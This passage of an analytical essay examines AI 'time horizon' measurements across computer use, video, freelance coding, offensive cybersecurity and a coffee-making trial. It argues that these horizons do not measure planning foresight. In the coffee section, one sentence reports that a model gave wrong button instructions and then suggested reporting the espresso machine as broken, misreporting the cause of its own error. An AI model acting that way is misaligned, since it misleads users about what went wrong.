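| Contest mathematics | Mock AIME | The exam's 180 minutes, divided among its 15 questions |
| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | 8, 20 or 40 minutes by difficulty, from the same researcher's experience |
| Computer use | OSWorld | Length of human demonstrations |
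| Driving | Tesla's driver-assistance system | Distance, at 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |
| Video questions | Video-MME | Length of the video |

For some benchmarks, METR also divided the human time by the human success rate. A 10-minute task that half of people fail counts as a 20-minute task, because that is the expected total time if people try it one after another until someone succeeds. METR didn't do this for its own software tasks, and warns that software horizons may be too short by comparison.

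Most benchmarks publish only one overall score per agent, which isn't enough to fit both a horizon and a slope. In those cases METR assumed the average slope from its software suite, about 0.87 in the units used here, and found the horizon that would produce the observed score. If an agent succeeds on 20% of tasks that all take people two minutes, the assumed slope gives a horizon of 24 seconds. If the true slope were 0.5, the horizon would be under 8 seconds, and if it were 1.5, about 48 seconds. The error from assuming the wrong slope grows as the score moves away from 50%.

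Driving needed a different method, so METR multiplied the average driving time between disengagements, when the human driver takes over, by ln 2. A car that averages an hour between disengagements therefore has a horizon of 42 minutes. This calculation uses the half-life model with a constant hazard rate.

By mid-2025, the best agents had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, contest mathematics and software tasks, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, where agents operate desktop programs or websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, so a software horizon of 100 minutes would correspond to 1 to 2.5 minutes of computer use. Computer use was improving at a similar pace, about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly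 slower than exponential.

All of these fields had benchmarks, and developers tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. METR notes that its data mostly lacks the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

### Newer figures for computer use

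The 2025 figures are out of date. In software, METR's highest estimate has risen to roughly 16 hours. In computer use, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 succeeds on 83.5% of tasks in the current version of the original benchmark, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. The model completes 20.6% of the 108 tasks in the new benchmark, where the median is about 1.6 hours. One such task is filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records while new messages arrive.

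If every task is treated as having the median length, METR's single-score method gives rough horizons of about 18 minutes on the old benchmark, after METR's correction for human failures, and about 20 minutes on the new one. The agreement is partly luck, since slopes between 0.6 and 1.5 would put the new benchmark's estimate between 10 and 39 minutes. Still, 20 minutes would be 8 to 20 times the level of March 2025, and about 1/36 of the 12-hour software horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The gap between the two fields seems to have persisted, though both have advanced a long way.

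The reasons for failure have changed more. METR quotes an analysis by the original OSWorld's developers, which found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of 550 failures. The agents often described the right steps in detail and then clicked in the wrong place, which the developers called "strong planning but weak execution capabilities". On the new benchmark, agents handle individual actions well, but they forget constraints, overlook information that arrives during the task, guess when they could ask the user, and skip checks. They spend less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors.

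A short horizon in computer use therefore reflected inaccurate clicking in the earlier period and poor tracking of a changing situation in the later one. Planning further ahead would not have made the clicks more accurate. It might help a little with the newer failures, but an agent that forgets a spending limit mainly needs better memory.

### Fields where length says little about difficulty

A time horizon is meaningful only if longer tasks are harder for the agent. METR therefore excluded a benchmark if doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for more than half of the models. This test required results for individual tasks or groups of tasks. For OSWorld, METR had assumed how steeply failure rises with task length, so it remained untested whether longer computer-use tasks are harder for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* provides mixed evidence, since agents complete almost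 none of the longest tasks but also fail many tasks that people find easy.

Task length strongly predicted failure on LiveCodeBench, perhaps because the longer problems there are also harder in other ways. On GPQA Diamond, it predicted failure fairly well for GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, but poorly for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best models did about as well on the questions that take people longer as on the quicker ones.

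Video length only weakly predicted whether Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer questions about a video. It answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall to 50% only for videos more than 1,000 minutes long. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps to answer a question, since the question stays the same length. A person with a video player can also skip most of an hour-long film, so the video's length is a poor estimate of how long a human would take.

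Long videos may contain a lot of irrelevant footage, so METR tested whether the amount of relevant footage affects success. It ran GPT-4o mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video that matter for the answer. The success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, but the 95% confidence interval included zero.

The formula still returns a horizon in such cases, but the number is almost arbitrary. With a slope of 0.1, an agent that succeeds on 60% of ten-minute tasks gets a horizon of nearly ten hours, while one that succeeds on 40% gets a horizon of ten seconds. A difference of 20 percentage points in success rate thus changes the horizon by a factor of more than 3,000. METR recommends reporting the plain success rate instead.

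SWE-Lancer is more puzzling. Its freelance jobs resemble the work in METR's suite, but OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on expensive jobs than on cheap ones. METR concludes that a "task value horizon" would probably mean nothing for this benchmark, and that the share of the available money an agent earns is a better measure.

The SWE-Lancer result is stronger evidence against price as a predictor of success than against human time. A client might pay more because a fault is urgent or because nobody accepted the first offer, and neither makes the repair take longer. Timing engineers on the same jobs would show whether human time also fails to predict success. Until someone does that, the result is a reason not to substitute a convenient proxy for human time, even within software.

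### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the most studied domain outside general software work. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five benchmarks of hacking tasks. A later study by the firm Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, used professional security experts as its baseline. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its own series of estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

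| | Peters | Lyptus Research | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human times | Fastest contest teams and AI-assisted estimates | Tests with ten professionals | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest |
| Success threshold | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Horizon | 6 minutes (mid-2025) | About 3 hours (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex) | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Doubling time | About 5 months | 5.7 months since 2024 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

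Taken together, the two 50% horizons imply a thirtyfold rise within about seven months, far more than either study's doubling time would produce. At one doubling every five months, six minutes would have grown to about 16 in that time. The remaining factor of roughly 11 probably comes mostly from differences in method rather than in what the agents can do. Peters based his human times mainly on the time of the first team to solve each contest problem, and accepts that this may be why his horizons were so far below METR's. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) adds that each model had only one attempt at each task and that all the longer tasks came from hacking contests.

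AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't yet know whether their results reflect a faster trend or a one-time jump.

The time horizons of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on AISI's tasks are hard to estimate precisely because, as in METR's suite, there are too few long tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without a limit the models succeed too often to calculate a horizon. The limit allows AISI to compare models, but the resulting horizons understate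 what they can do.

AISI also runs simulated attacks on small, undefended company networks, which it considers tests of sustained planning and execution. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved attack in 3 of 10. AISI doesn't calculate time horizons from these simulations because it has only two. They may come closer to testing foresight than the single tasks do, but an agent could complete many steps without planning far ahead, by using each new piece of access to gain the next.

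### Two minutes of making coffee

METR has also cited a horizon of about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at making coffee. The figure comes from one informal trial, described in *can claude teach me to make coffee*, in which a blogger in London sent the model photographs of his flat and followed its instructions until he had made coffee.

Claude mistook a saucepan for a kettle, a blue mug for a black French press, and cocoa powder for instant coffee. The instant coffee was beside the cocoa. Claude never found the kettle, which was on a counter it hadn't asked to see.

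A commenter counted three mistakes that Claude couldn't have recovered from without help, and guessed that an experienced person would need seven minutes for the task in an unfamiliar kitchen. That is one such mistake per 2.3 minutes of human time. Multiplying by ln 2 gives a horizon of 1.6 minutes, with a 95% interval from 33 seconds to 8 minutes. A 20-minute horizon is very unlikely, because it would give only a 0.2% chance of three or more such mistakes in seven minutes.

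Since a person did all the walking and pouring, the two minutes reflect poor recognition and search. With a robot, the figure would also reflect failures of movement. It gives hardly any information about lookahead, and another commenter thought Claude had mostly got the sequence of steps right. Still, better planning might have prevented some lapses. Claude could have asked for several wide photographs of the kitchen before settling on the saucepan, and it didn't ask the blogger to find milk and sugar before making the coffee.

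Later trials by readers support the emphasis on vision. GPT-5.5 helped its user make a cup of coffee in six minutes with at most one failure, and Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both failed badly in another reader's kitchen, even though the reader thought their vision was much better than Sonnet's. One of them had been telling him to press the wrong button on the espresso machine, then suggested reporting to its owner that it was broken. These were single trials in different homes, so they aren't enough to rank the models.

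Anthropic saw a similar gap between knowing what to do and doing it when Claude had to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Claude got the robot behind the ball, in position to knock it back, but couldn't adjust quickly enough when the ball rolled off course. People without much robotics experience failed at the same stage.

### An argument from the differences

These differences support an argument against reading a time horizon as a measure of foresight:

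1. If an agent's planning horizon is one general property, the agent looks about equally far ahead in every field.
2. If a time horizon measures that property, the agent's time horizons should be about equal in every field.
3. Time horizons differ between fields by a factor of 40 to 100.
4. So either the planning horizon isn't one general property, or time horizons measure something else.

The measurements behind the third premise are rough. METR compared the best agents in each field, which weren't always the same agents. A crude comparison within one model is possible for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Assuming a constant hazard rate, its coffee horizon at 80% success would be about half a minute. Its horizon on AISI's cyber tasks is 16 minutes, about 30 times as long, but only about six times as long if the coffee horizon is at the top of its estimated range.

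Errors in human times could also account for part of the gap. ErnestScribbler estimated the effect of a consistent error in METR's baselines at a factor of 2.3, and the two cyber studies differ by much more than that. A hundredfold gap in minutes may also exaggerate the gap in ability. On METR's software tasks, Fithian found that difficulty changed little between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and that range covers more than half of a hundredfold gap on a logarithmic scale. Even so, the time horizons for computer use and software would be equal only if there were several large errors in the same direction.

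The first premise is easier to doubt, because people also plan further ahead in fields they know. A chess master who compares positions many moves ahead may not know where to go after the next turn in an unfamiliar city. If agents are like this, each one has a separate planning horizon for each field, and its time horizons could in principle track them. The argument would then refute the claim that a long time horizon in software shows foresight in general, but not the narrower claim that it shows foresight in software.

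The second premise mixes units, because an agent looks ahead over its own steps, while a time horizon is measured in minutes of human work. Original OSWorld tasks average about 30 steps for two minutes of human work, or four seconds of human work per step. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318 steps for tasks with a median of 1.6 hours, or about 18 seconds per step. An agent that always looks 20 steps ahead would therefore cover 80 seconds of human work on the original tasks and six minutes on *OSWorld 2.0*. If each step in a programming task replaced five minutes of a person's work, the same lookahead would cover 100 minutes. So a planning horizon with a fixed number of steps could by itself produce large differences in human time.

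Weak perception may also hide an agent's long planning horizon. Early computer-use agents, for example, wrote good plans but missed the button they meant to click. This fits the conclusion that time horizons measure something other than how far ahead an agent plans, and it means that a two-minute time horizon for making coffee is not evidence of a two-minute planning horizon.

Similar growth rates could reflect a shared ability, possibly including planning, with obstacles such as poor vision setting the level in each field. They could also reflect larger models and more training, which would raise performance in many fields at once. Growth rates also varied, with doubling times ranging from about 3 months for contest mathematics to 20 months for Tesla's driving. Results are uneven even within one company's research, where OpenAI's agents do far better at monitoring training runs than at writing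 code to serve its models.

### Isolating planning across fields

A fair comparison of planning across fields would test the same agent in each one and measure lookahead in the same unit, such as the number of decisions between a choice and its consequence. Each field would need pairs of tasks that take people equally long, with only one task in each pair where a choice that looks good at first leads to a worse result later. Some tasks would also need a version that includes an expert's plan. The table shows invented success rates for one agent.

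| Field | Little lookahead | Ten decisions of lookahead | Ten decisions, plan supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 90% | 50% | 88% |
| Computer use | 45% | 25% | 44% |

The agent is much weaker at computer use than at programming, and its time horizon there would be much shorter. Yet when tasks require lookahead, its success rate falls by the same proportion, 44%, in both fields, and giving it a plan restores nearly all of the loss. This would suggest that the same planning limit applies in both fields, despite the difference in skill. If success instead fell from 90% to 80% in programming but from 45% to 10% in computer use, planning ability would seem to depend on the field.

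The tests also need to keep perception and movement from affecting the result. In the coffee test, someone could replace the photographs with an accurate written description of every cupboard, so Claude wouldn't have to recognise a kettle. For robots, Anthropic has tried having a language model supervise a separate system that turns images and instructions into movements. Earlier models made that system perform much worse, while the best current ones preserve most of its performance and help somewhat with tasks it can't do alone. That help could still come from recognising objects better, so the supervised tasks would also have to differ in how much planning ahead they require.

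Human times would have to come from comparable people working under the same rules, or the comparison could reproduce the tenfold difference between the cyber studies. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, notes that few benchmarks report human completion time. Even fewer could supply matched pairs, because their designers rarely record how far ahead a task requires someone to plan.
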